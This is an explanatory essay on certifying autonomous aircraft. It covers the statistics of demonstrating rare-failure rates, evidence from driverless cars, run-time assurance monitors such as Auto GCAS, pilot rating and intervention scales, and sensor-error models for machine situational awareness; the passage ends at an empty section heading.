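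### The same arithmetic for a pilot

A helicopter aircraft commander needs at least 500 flight hours. If a candidate has flown them without an accident, the bound is 3/500 per hour, or 600 accidents per 100,000 hours. In recent years the US Navy has had very roughly one or two Class A flight mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Class A is the most serious category, for accidents that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or do millions of dollars of damage. The candidate's record rules out only a pilot who is several hundred times as dangerous as the average. A pilot ten times as dangerous as average would have about a 93% chance of reaching 500 hours without a Class A mishap.

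Human qualification therefore rests mostly on what is known about pilots in general, rather than on the candidate's own accident record. The low mishap rate comes from the many hours flown by earlier pilots, who went through similar training and passed similar boards. The commanding officer assumes that the candidate belongs to the same population, and uses the check flights and the board to look for signs to the contrary.

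A new decision engine has no such population to draw on. To show a rate of 1.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours from its own record alone, it would need 200,000 hours without a mishap. NAVAIR's target for its Category 1 unmanned aircraft, one loss in 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 hours. The Category 2 target, one loss in 10,000 hours, would take 30,000 hours, which a large programme could reach by flying 30 aircraft with the same software for 1,000 hours each.

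### Failures too rare to observe

The usual requirement for the most critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same bound, demonstrating this takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is over 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or over 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that the requirement is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The paper also noted that the figure excluded software faults, so manufacturers did not have to show that their software met it.

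In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that such software is reliable enough. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

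They then looked at two apparent shortcuts. The first is to track how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails independently once in a million runs, then two of them should fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs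 are hard for everyone. For example, three landing programs written by different teams might well all misjudge the same bush.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. An observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To reasonably expect more, the observer must have started with good reasons to think the program reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers are unlikely to find any particular such fault, though a large fleet will encounter some of them.

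These results are over 30 years old, but they follow from arithmetic, not from the technology of the time. The test time needed does depend on how often the software acts. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second. For a program that takes one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same target. Choosing a landing place is closer to this case, since a helicopter does it a few times per mission. The difficulty then lies in supplying realistic inputs and judging whether each choice was right. Judging a choice can take much longer than running the program.

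Testing can also support more modest claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore, who worked for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is concerned that standards will therefore not require quantification, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

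### What driverless cars have shown

This kind of evidence has been collected more extensively for driverless cars than for aircraft. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they match human drivers in the United States. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

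| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

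A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They also noted that the human death rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes. By Kalra and Paddock's simplest formula, showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles. The cars would have about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well. The objection is sound for a 50% improvement, because the same formula gives a distance with fewer than three expected deaths. It doesn't affect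 the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a record with no deaths.

The assumption about fleet size is more out of date than the statistics. Waymo alone had about 2,500 driverless cars by late 2025. Driving non-stop, a fleet that size would cover 275 million miles in about six months.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, covers driving with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Its baseline was the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. Its rate of injury crashes between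 vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (87% to 99%).

Waymo employees wrote the paper, but it is still good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in those places. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few of them. The mileage was too small to show much about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over that distance, with a better than even chance of none. The baseline also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver in a new car.

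Waymo drove these miles after it had removed the driver, so they can't have justified that decision. Whoever approves a first flight without a safety pilot has the same problem, because the evidence that would settle whether the aircraft is reliable enough comes mostly from flying without one.

### Replacing trials with assumptions

Engineers need fewer trials if they assume something that the trials would otherwise have to show. They can use evidence from before the test, such as proofs, the record of earlier versions, or the developer's methods. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock for leaving out such evidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives.

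Bayesian methods combine such a prior belief with test results, which makes it tempting to choose a convenient belief. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by using one partial statement from an expert and assuming the worst about whatever it leaves open. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for an expert who is not certain of a claim. If she is 95% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, there is a 5% chance that it is worse, and in the worst case it would then fail every time. The probability of failure on the next use could therefore be as high as 5.1%, about fifty times the rate in her claim.

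Clean trials reduce that remaining doubt. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that a landing program fails at most once in 10,000 landings, and want to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst case consistent with their belief is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After *n* clean landings, the odds in favour of the better rate are

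(0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ) ÷ (0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

To be 95% sure, they need odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 1,730 clean landings instead of 3,000. If they had started 90% sure, they would need about 830.

This method needs fewer landings because it assumes that the engineers' initial 80% or 90% confidence is justified. That confidence must also concern a failure rate well below the target. If the engineers were only 80% sure that the program fails at most once in 1,000 landings, no number of clean landings would guarantee them more than 80% confidence, because a program exactly at the limit and one just over it would pass almost equally often.

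Good grounds for a strong prior belief are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every previous project. With no other information, *n* successes out of *n* give a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next project will succeed, so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as a program's structure or how often defects are detected, because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence.

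In a designed experiment, engineers choose the test conditions deliberately so that they need fewer trials. If ten conditions can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights can include every pairing of two conditions. This is enough if failures come from one condition or two together, but it can miss a fault that needs dust, a slope and a low sun together. With measured quantities, engineers also tend to assume that the results change smoothly between the values they tested. Costello, for example, ran 729 simulations of six kinds of sensor error and fitted an equation to the results. Smoothness is often a fair assumption for sensor errors, but Littlewood and Strigini warn against it for software, which can fail on one combination of events and work well on similar ones. Engineers also can't get a failure rate in service from a designed experiment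 unless they know how often each condition occurs there.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes statistical model checking, in which engineers run a simulation many times with random inputs and count each run as a pass or a fail. Three million simulated landings without a failure would bound the failure rate in the simulator at about one in a million. That bound applies to real landings only if the simulator includes everything that matters. If one real landing in a hundred involves something that the simulator leaves out, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A simulator that left out TALOS's processing delay and the sandbags would have missed two of the problems that the flights revealed.

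### Concentrating on the dangerous cases

Most simulated trials are uneventful, so they use computing time without revealing much. Suppose one landing in 10,000 involves a wire hidden by trees. Testers could simulate 300 landings with a hidden wire instead of waiting for one to turn up. If the program avoids the wire every time, they can be about 95% confident that it hits a hidden wire at most 1% of the time when there is one, and so that such crashes happen in at most one in a million landings overall. Random testing would need three million landings to establish the same limit.

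Importance sampling generalises this. Testers make dangerous events more common than in reality, then weight each result to compensate. If they make an event 1,000 times as common, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

It is hard to know which traffic events to make more common, because a crash usually results from a sequence of small moves by several drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car under test to choose when to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. To make the training practical, they removed moments that could not affect safety from the data. They also tested a real automated car on two tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software. They report that the method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary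 testing.

This method replaces the missing trials with knowledge of how often real drivers do each dangerous thing. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from that cause will be ten times too low. Later in 2023, Yan and colleagues worked on this weakness in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. They trained simulated traffic on recordings of real roads and checked that it reproduced how often real vehicles crash and nearly crash. Helicopter landings at unprepared sites have no comparable stock of recordings. Military systems face a further problem. The method gives rare events little weight, but an enemy who discovers a rare event that defeats the software can make it common.

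### When the conditions or the software change

All these methods assume that the machine will keep working in conditions like those of the test. Suppose a landing program fails once in 1,000 landings in clear air and once in 20 in dust. If 1% of its test landings are dusty, it will fail about 0.15% of the time. If the Navy then sends it to a desert where half the landings are dusty, the same software will fail about 2.6% of the time, 17 times as often. Testers who recorded the conditions could have predicted this, but not the effect of a condition that never came up. For example, landings at Quantico did not reveal the trouble TALOS would have with desert brush.

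An update also weakens the evidence from earlier testing, and even a fix can make the system less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that testing alone can give confidence in a fix only if the program runs for a long time without a failure caused by that fix. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes one landing in 20 fail. On average, that adds one failure in 2,000 landings, which is half of what a limit of one in 1,000 allows.

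Restarting the count after every update would mean another 3,000 clean landings, and by then the developer would probably have another update ready. Engineers can keep using some of the old evidence if they can show that the change affects only part of the program. They can also feed recorded flights to both versions and examine every case in which the decisions differ. This is a good way to find unintended changes, but only in recorded situations, and after the first different decision the recording no longer shows what the aircraft's sensors would have detected.

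Fleet statistics have the same weakness. Waymo updated its software during the several years it took to drive its 56.7 million miles, so the crash rates are averages over many versions. They are evidence about the current version only if the updates were mostly improvements, which is a plausible assumption about the company's engineering. For a similar reason, Tate and colleagues conclude that most systems that keep learning in service will need continuous certification.

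## Can an unverified system be kept within verified limits?

In run-time assurance, a verified monitor overrides an unverified controller before the aircraft leaves safe limits. The aim is to keep safety from depending on the controller's software, so that updates to it matter less. Engineers still have to verify the monitor and whatever takes over, but both can be fairly simple and can stay the same while developers change the controller. Costello and Xu's corridor for aerial refuelling is an example.

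*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common arrangement called the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller flies the aircraft while a monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross a limit. If it is, a switch gives control to a backup controller that does something simple, such as stopping in a hover or pulling up. The monitor doesn't examine how the unverified controller works, so that controller can be a neural network, ordinary code or a person.

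### When to switch

A monitor that waits until the vehicle reaches a limit will act too late. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. They therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on. If the monitor switches control to a backup, these are the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits.

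Before passing on a command *u*, the monitor predicts the state *F*(*x*, *u*) that the vehicle will reach by the next check if it starts from state *x* and carries out the command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in the safe set. If the prediction is accurate, a vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever the controller commands.

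Suppose a helicopter is flying towards a line of trees at 20 metres per second. The backup can slow it at 2.5 metres per second squared, but takes one second to start. At speed *v*, with delay *t* and deceleration *b*, the helicopter needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 1 + 400/5 = 100 metres.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the helicopter covers 2 metres between checks. At 103 metres from the trees, it will still have 101 metres at the next check, so the monitor lets the controller carry on. At 101 metres, the next check would come at 99 metres, which is too late, so the monitor switches immediately and the helicopter stops a metre short of the trees.

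This assumes the speed stays constant during the one-second delay. Because nobody has verified the controller, the monitor has to allow for the controller speeding up the helicopter in that time. If it accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, the helicopter would cover 21 metres in that second and need another 97 to stop, so the monitor would have to act at about 118 metres.

A formula gives the safe set for motion in a straight line, but the safe set of a real aircraft is much harder to calculate. Engineers can work out part of it in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight. The simulated manoeuvre has to end in a state the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a hover or, for an aeroplane, a circle clear of obstacles. Errors in the simulation can grow larger over a longer manoeuvre.

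Simulation in flight also allows an unverified program to generate escape routes. A verified check accepts or rejects each one, and the aircraft saves the last route that passed. If the program fails to find another, the aircraft can still follow the saved route.

### Altering a command instead of replacing it

Switching to the backup can be abrupt. Near the threshold, control may pass rapidly back and forth, which wears out the machinery. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until some further condition holds. Alternatively, they can use a filter, which changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires.

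In the helicopter example, leave out the delay and let *d* be the distance to the trees. The quantity *h* = 5*d* − *v*² is positive as long as the helicopter has more than enough room to stop. A filter can limit how quickly *h* shrinks, for example by requiring its rate of change to be at least −*h* per second. The greatest acceleration that the filter allows is then

*a* = *h*/(2*v*) − 2.5.

When the helicopter is 120 metres from the trees and flying at 20 metres per second, the controller may accelerate it at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 100 metres, the controller may hold that speed but not increase it. If the helicopter were still flying at 20 metres per second at 90 metres, it would have to brake at half the maximum rate, and at 80 metres it would have to brake fully. A switch would not restrict the controller until about 80 metres, and would then apply full braking.

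The filter gives a smoother ride but intervenes earlier and usually needs more computing. Engineers generally also have to find a suitable *h*, which is hard for a complex aircraft. A switch with a preplanned manoeuvre is probably easier to certify, because reviewers can examine the one manoeuvre it will perform. Hobbs and colleagues note that the first published standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft was based on Simplex.

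### What the standard requires

The current edition of that standard, F3269, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by ASTM, an international standards body. The standard's design has four verified components. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for problems, a recovery function provides the safe alternative, and a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft.

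Designers must define outer bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, and a threshold inside them at which recovery begins. They must also account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. In the helicopter example, the trees are the outer bound and the threshold is 100 metres from them.

The standard also defines coverage, the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

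coverage = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some recovery function covers).

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If a helicopter can detect trees on a hot day but lacks the power to hover, hot days are outside its coverage. Designers must ensure that nobody relies on the system outside that coverage. Coverage in this sense is a more exact version of Costello's clearance envelope.

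ASTM intends the 2021 edition of its run-time assurance standard to let developers upgrade the controller after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. That would help with software that developers update often or that learns in service. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller.

Suppose a controller brings a helicopter to the threshold once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every 10,000 such cases. The helicopter will then have a collision about once in a million hours. Testers could support the 1-in-10,000 figure with 30,000 recoveries in a good simulator without a failure, whereas showing the overall rate directly would take three million flight hours without a collision. But if an update makes the controller reach the threshold every hour, collisions become 100 times as frequent, even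 though the monitor is no worse. The calculation is also valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does. If both use the same lidar, a patch of dust could make them fail at the same time.

### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots by taking over an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. In ASTM's worked example of such a system, the pilot is the "unassured function". ASTM notes that the pilot's licence doesn't fully address the ways a person can fail.

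In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path would touch the terrain, with a buffer added, the system takes control and performs its only manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the jet will clear the ground.

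Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues consider this ranking critical to pilots' acceptance of it. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off.

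To find out when pilots would consider an intervention needless, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their anxiety and the timing. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds as the criterion. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a later intervention should not be a nuisance. At 400 knots, a jet travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

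The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and according to Air Force Magazine it saved two pilots within four months. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the higher one may just include a more recent save.

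Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science reports two cases in which pilots lost consciousness, then came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving their lives, which seems fair, since it had started the recovery while they were unconscious.

AFRL also says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is the developer's figure for the system's capability, not its record in service. Even so, the saves show that pilots will accept an automatic override if it rarely bothers them.

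This success doesn't carry over directly to autonomous aircraft, because terrain is fixed and mapped, and trained pilots seldom need rescuing. A learned controller might approach the limits much more often, and near obstacles that aren't on any map. On some test flights, a person still acts as the monitor. Search did this with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft when he sent it onto a pre-planned heading, and safety pilots do it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown learned software.

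The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends run-time assurance as a "wrapper" around software under test, so that testers can try riskier behaviour without losing the vehicle. Developers can also use it while a program learns by trial and error. But a program rewarded for speed may not learn to brake if a run-time assurance filter always stops it in time, and it may then depend on the filter in service. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to combine run-time assurance with learning during training as an open research question.

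### When the monitor has the wrong information

TALOS took seconds to add trees to its map. Suppose the helicopter in the braking example has a three-second delay, but its engineers designed the monitor for one second. The switching rule is correct, but the wrong delay makes the monitor switch too late, at 100 metres. The helicopter covers 60 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the trees at about 14 metres per second.

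Engineers can add separate sensors for the monitor and check that their readings agree. F3269 requires checks of this kind, and they are good at catching a broken sensor or a frozen signal. They are less useful for detecting data that is plausible but incomplete, such as a height map with a tree missing. Extra sensors also add weight, cost and verification work.

The monitor can instead act early enough to allow for the worst errors within a given range. If the helicopter's delay could be as long as two seconds, its deceleration as low as 2 metres per second squared and its distance reading as much as 10 metres too high, the threshold rises from 100 metres to 150. The guarantee holds as long as the errors stay within that range, but the helicopter has to slow down or stay further from obstacles.

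Auto GCAS also stops intervening when equipment it depends on fails, because acting on a false reading could fly the jet into the ground. This is sensible when a pilot can keep flying the jet. Without a pilot, the aircraft would have an unverified controller and no protection, so it needs another backup that works without the failed equipment.

### When there is nowhere safe to go

Hovering or circling is safe only until fuel runs low, and sometimes the aircraft can do neither. The standard solution is to enter a situation only if there is a safe way to leave it, as Costello's landing rules already require. A correct safe set excludes situations the aircraft cannot safely leave, but the aircraft must then reject some landing sites where a pilot might accept the risk.

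A monitor with several backup manoeuvres can wait to intervene until only one of them would still work. One experimental system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine. But engineers have to verify every manoeuvre and the rule for choosing between them.

Backups can also conflict. A climb away from the ground may take an aircraft into a forbidden area or towards another aircraft. A single system that considers every limit together can choose a better escape route, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that this approach greatly increases cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but they may avoid the most urgent danger by crossing another boundary. That may be acceptable if the boundary is only administrative, but not if it marks the edge of a firing range in use.

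### Bad decisions inside the limits

Run-time assurance is a list of prohibitions, so it covers only the harms that someone thought to write down. The monitor does not intervene if a helicopter delivers water to the wrong unit or turns back when the marines badly need it.

Designers can add limits for more kinds of decisions. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested monitors, in which one keeps the aircraft stable, another checks its guidance commands, a third checks its route and a fourth checks how the system assigns tasks. The third would catch a route through forbidden airspace. But while the equations of motion help define a safe set for braking, there are no such equations for whether a delivery is worth the risk.

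Even a limit that is easy to state can be hard to enforce. A rule that the helicopter must land at least 30 metres from any person would rule out some spots TALOS might choose. To apply it, the monitor has to detect people, probably with a neural network that is itself difficult to verify. The monitor could avoid using such a network by treating every object of roughly human size as a person, but then a few bushes or fence posts would close a landing zone.

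### How much caution is too much?

A monitor that intervenes too readily also causes problems. Suppose a collision threatens once in 100,000 flight hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000. It will intervene needlessly about 100 times for every time it is needed. F-16 pilots would turn such a system off. On an unmanned supply helicopter, each false alarm could cause the aircraft to abandon a delivery.

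Auto GCAS has a setting with smaller buffers, which pilots can select for flying close to the ground. It causes fewer needless interventions but gives less protection. An autonomous helicopter could have a similar setting for urgent missions, and the commander who selected it would be accepting the extra risk.

Needless interventions are harder to identify when no pilot is flying. The 1.5-second criterion for Auto GCAS came from people's sense of when they had to pull up, and software has no equivalent. A learned controller that is still heading for the trees two seconds before the last safe moment may be about to turn away, or it may not have detected them. Testers can rerun the flight in a simulator with the monitor switched off to see whether the controller turns in time. If it usually does, they may be able to reduce the margin. If it often crashes, it isn't ready to fly, even if the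 monitor has caught every mistake so far.

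## What measures could replace an expert's opinion?

Run-time assurance doesn't show whether software chooses well inside its limits. So far, pilots and commanding officers have had to judge that, but their opinions don't give designers a standard to build to. Aircraft designers had the same problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when they had no clear idea of what would make an aircraft satisfactory to fly. According to *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu, 2021), people doubted that objective standards were feasible for something so subjective. By the 1940s there were numerical specifications, such as a limit on how steeply control-stick force could increase.

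### Turning pilots' opinions into design limits

Test pilots still needed a common way to report what they felt. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969), by George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, set out the scale that became standard. After flying a defined task, the pilot answers up to three questions.

| Question | Rating if the answer is no |
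|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 |
| Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable workload? | 7 to 9 |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | 4 to 6 |

A pilot who answers yes to all three questions gives a rating from 1 to 3. The pilot then chooses the exact number by matching it to a short description. Suppose the test team has defined desired performance as holding altitude within 50 feet, and adequate performance as holding it within 100. A pilot who can stay within 100 feet only by working very hard gives a rating of 6.

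Engineers could then look for physical characteristics associated with good ratings. Two of these are how quickly the nose bobs up and down after a sharp movement of the stick and how soon the motion dies away. The US military specification for flying qualities relates this motion to bands of ratings, so before anyone flies the aircraft, a designer can calculate whether pilots are likely to be satisfied with it.

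The ratings put aircraft in order but don't measure how far apart they are. If one pilot rates an aircraft 2 and another rates it 8, the average of 5 describes neither pilot's experience, and the engineers would do better to ask why the two disagreed.

The Navy adapted this scale to measure a test pilot's confidence in automatic carrier landings. A ship's landing system must get a 3 or better to be certified, and engineers use the ratings to adjust it during testing. The test team on the AACUS helicopter borrowed the Navy's scale. TALOS got a 5 for flying close to trees and a 6 for planning a route through them.

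Either rating would have been bad enough to fail a carrier landing system, but Costello's count of good landings showed no problem on either flight, so the ratings were the better measure in that respect. The scale works less well for decisions than for handling, because pilots can feel their own effort when handling an aircraft but have to notice a machine's mistakes when rating its route. A pilot who overlooks the same wire as the machine may give the flight a 1, the best rating.

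### Rating and counting interventions

Robert Joslin, a former military test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, points out in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that existing scales rate the pilot and machine together, so a skilled pilot can make a poor machine look better. He proposes rating each time a pilot overrides the automation, or does something it failed to do, to keep the flight safe. The score depends on what the pilot prevented and on whether a written procedure covered the response.

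| What the pilot prevented | Existing procedure | Improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The even scores are probably the most useful to a certifying authority, because they mark situations that nobody had written a procedure for. But a developer could lower these scores without improving the machine. If a failure scores a 6 and the team then adds the pilot's improvised response to the checklist, the same failure will score a 5 next time.

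Flight-test reports are mostly proprietary, so Joslin tried the scale on reports that pilots volunteered to a US aviation safety database. He described the results in a 2026 talk, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*. One pilot stepped in because the guidance display showed the aircraft exactly on course when it was about to miss the runway, which scored a 5. Another had to deal with an aircraft flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250, which scored a 1.

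Under Joslin's rules, any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing goes in the top band, even if the correction was small. This makes scoring simple but can mislead. When the safety pilot took over to land at the marines' sandbags, nobody was in danger, so the takeover may not count as an intervention by Joslin's definition. If the team did count it, it would score at least a 5.

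The rule may also help explain a discrepancy in his results. In the talk, Joslin described a roughly even split between emergency and normal interventions. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that most of the 35 relevant cases scored as emergencies. Either way, the database can't be used to calculate a rate, because it doesn't record the flights on which the automation worked.

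A test team can calculate a failure rate, but it must first decide what counts as a failure. For the 21 AACUS flights, the rate per flight is zero if the team counts only landings aborted for safety or because a requirement was broken, about 10% if it counts takeovers to avoid trees, and about 24% or more if it counts every takeover.

The intervention rate also depends on the pilot watching. One pilot takes over at the first doubt, and another waits to see whether the machine recovers. A developer can reduce the rate by telling pilots to wait, choosing easier sites, or flying further between landings and reporting interventions per hour. The rate may also fall because the pilot has stopped paying attention. Joslin recommends checking whether each intervention was appropriate, since an unnecessary one can reduce safety margins. Testers also need to look for missed interventions, for instance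 by having other pilots review the recordings.

### Measuring a machine's situational awareness

Cooper and Harper's successors could relate a pilot's opinion to the physics of the aircraft. Costello and Xu looked for a similar quantity underlying a machine's judgement, and chose the accuracy of its sensors. Situational awareness means perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting how they will change. Researchers measure it in pilots by pausing a simulation to ask them questions, or by questioning them afterwards. A machine is easier to examine, because testers can read its estimate of another aircraft's position and compare it with the actual position.

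In one simulation, an unarmed surveillance aircraft supports troops over hostile territory. If an enemy aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, it must withdraw, though it may keep working and return later. If the enemy comes within 10 nautical miles, it must flee and abandon the mission. Leaving too early deprives the troops of support, and leaving too late may get the aircraft shot down.

The surveillance aircraft has a radar and an infrared sensor. Each measures the enemy's bearing, elevation and range, so there are six possible errors. Costello and Xu set the typical size (the standard deviation) of each error to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the ranges. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and they ran one simulation of each. The enemy started 60 miles away and flew straight at the surveillance aircraft at 300 knots. Software combined the two sensors' readings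 into one track, and the researchers recorded how far the track was from the real enemy aircraft when the enemy was 20 and 10 miles away.

They then fitted a linear equation to each set of distances. Let *b*, *e* and *r* be the errors in bearing, elevation and range, with the subscript 1 for the infrared sensor and 2 for the radar. The predicted track errors in metres are

*D*₂₀ = −528.34 + 57.43*b*₁ + 54.11*e*₁ + 4.65*r*₁ + 54.65*b*₂ + 61.38*e*₂ − 10.21*r*₂

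*D*₁₀ = −441.69 + 49.67*b*₁ + 46.85*e*₁ − 4.61*r*₁ + 47.58*b*₂ + 53.09*e*₂ − 15.64*r*₂.

The adjusted R-squared values are 0.822 and 0.818, so the equations account for about 82% of the variation between runs. Four senior naval officers with experience of such missions helped set the acceptable track error at under 800 metres at 20 miles and under 400 metres at 10 miles. Because the equations' average error was at worst just under 10%, Costello and Xu tightened the limits to 727 and 363 metres.

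Suppose all six errors are 5. The coefficients in the equation for 20 miles add up to 222.01, so the predicted error is 5 × 222.01 − 528.34, or about 582 metres. This is under the limit of 727, so the aircraft may decide for itself whether to withdraw. At 10 miles, the predicted error is 5 × 176.94 − 441.69, or about 443 metres. This is over the limit of 363, so the aircraft's information isn't good enough for the decision to flee. A designer can also calculate that reducing the radar's elevation error from 5 degrees to 3 would lower the 10-mile prediction to about 337 metres, which passes.

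Costello and Xu checked the equations on 25 further runs with randomly chosen errors. The predictions were off by 6.2% on average at 20 miles and 9.3% at 10, but the worst was off by 30%, which the 10% allowance doesn't cover. Even so, the tightened limits worked fairly well as a cautious screening test, with no unsafe approvals in these runs. All 25 verdicts at 20 miles were right. At 10 miles, the limit correctly rejected the ten runs with an error over 400 metres, but it also rejected seven of the 15 with an acceptable error.

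### Where the equations break down

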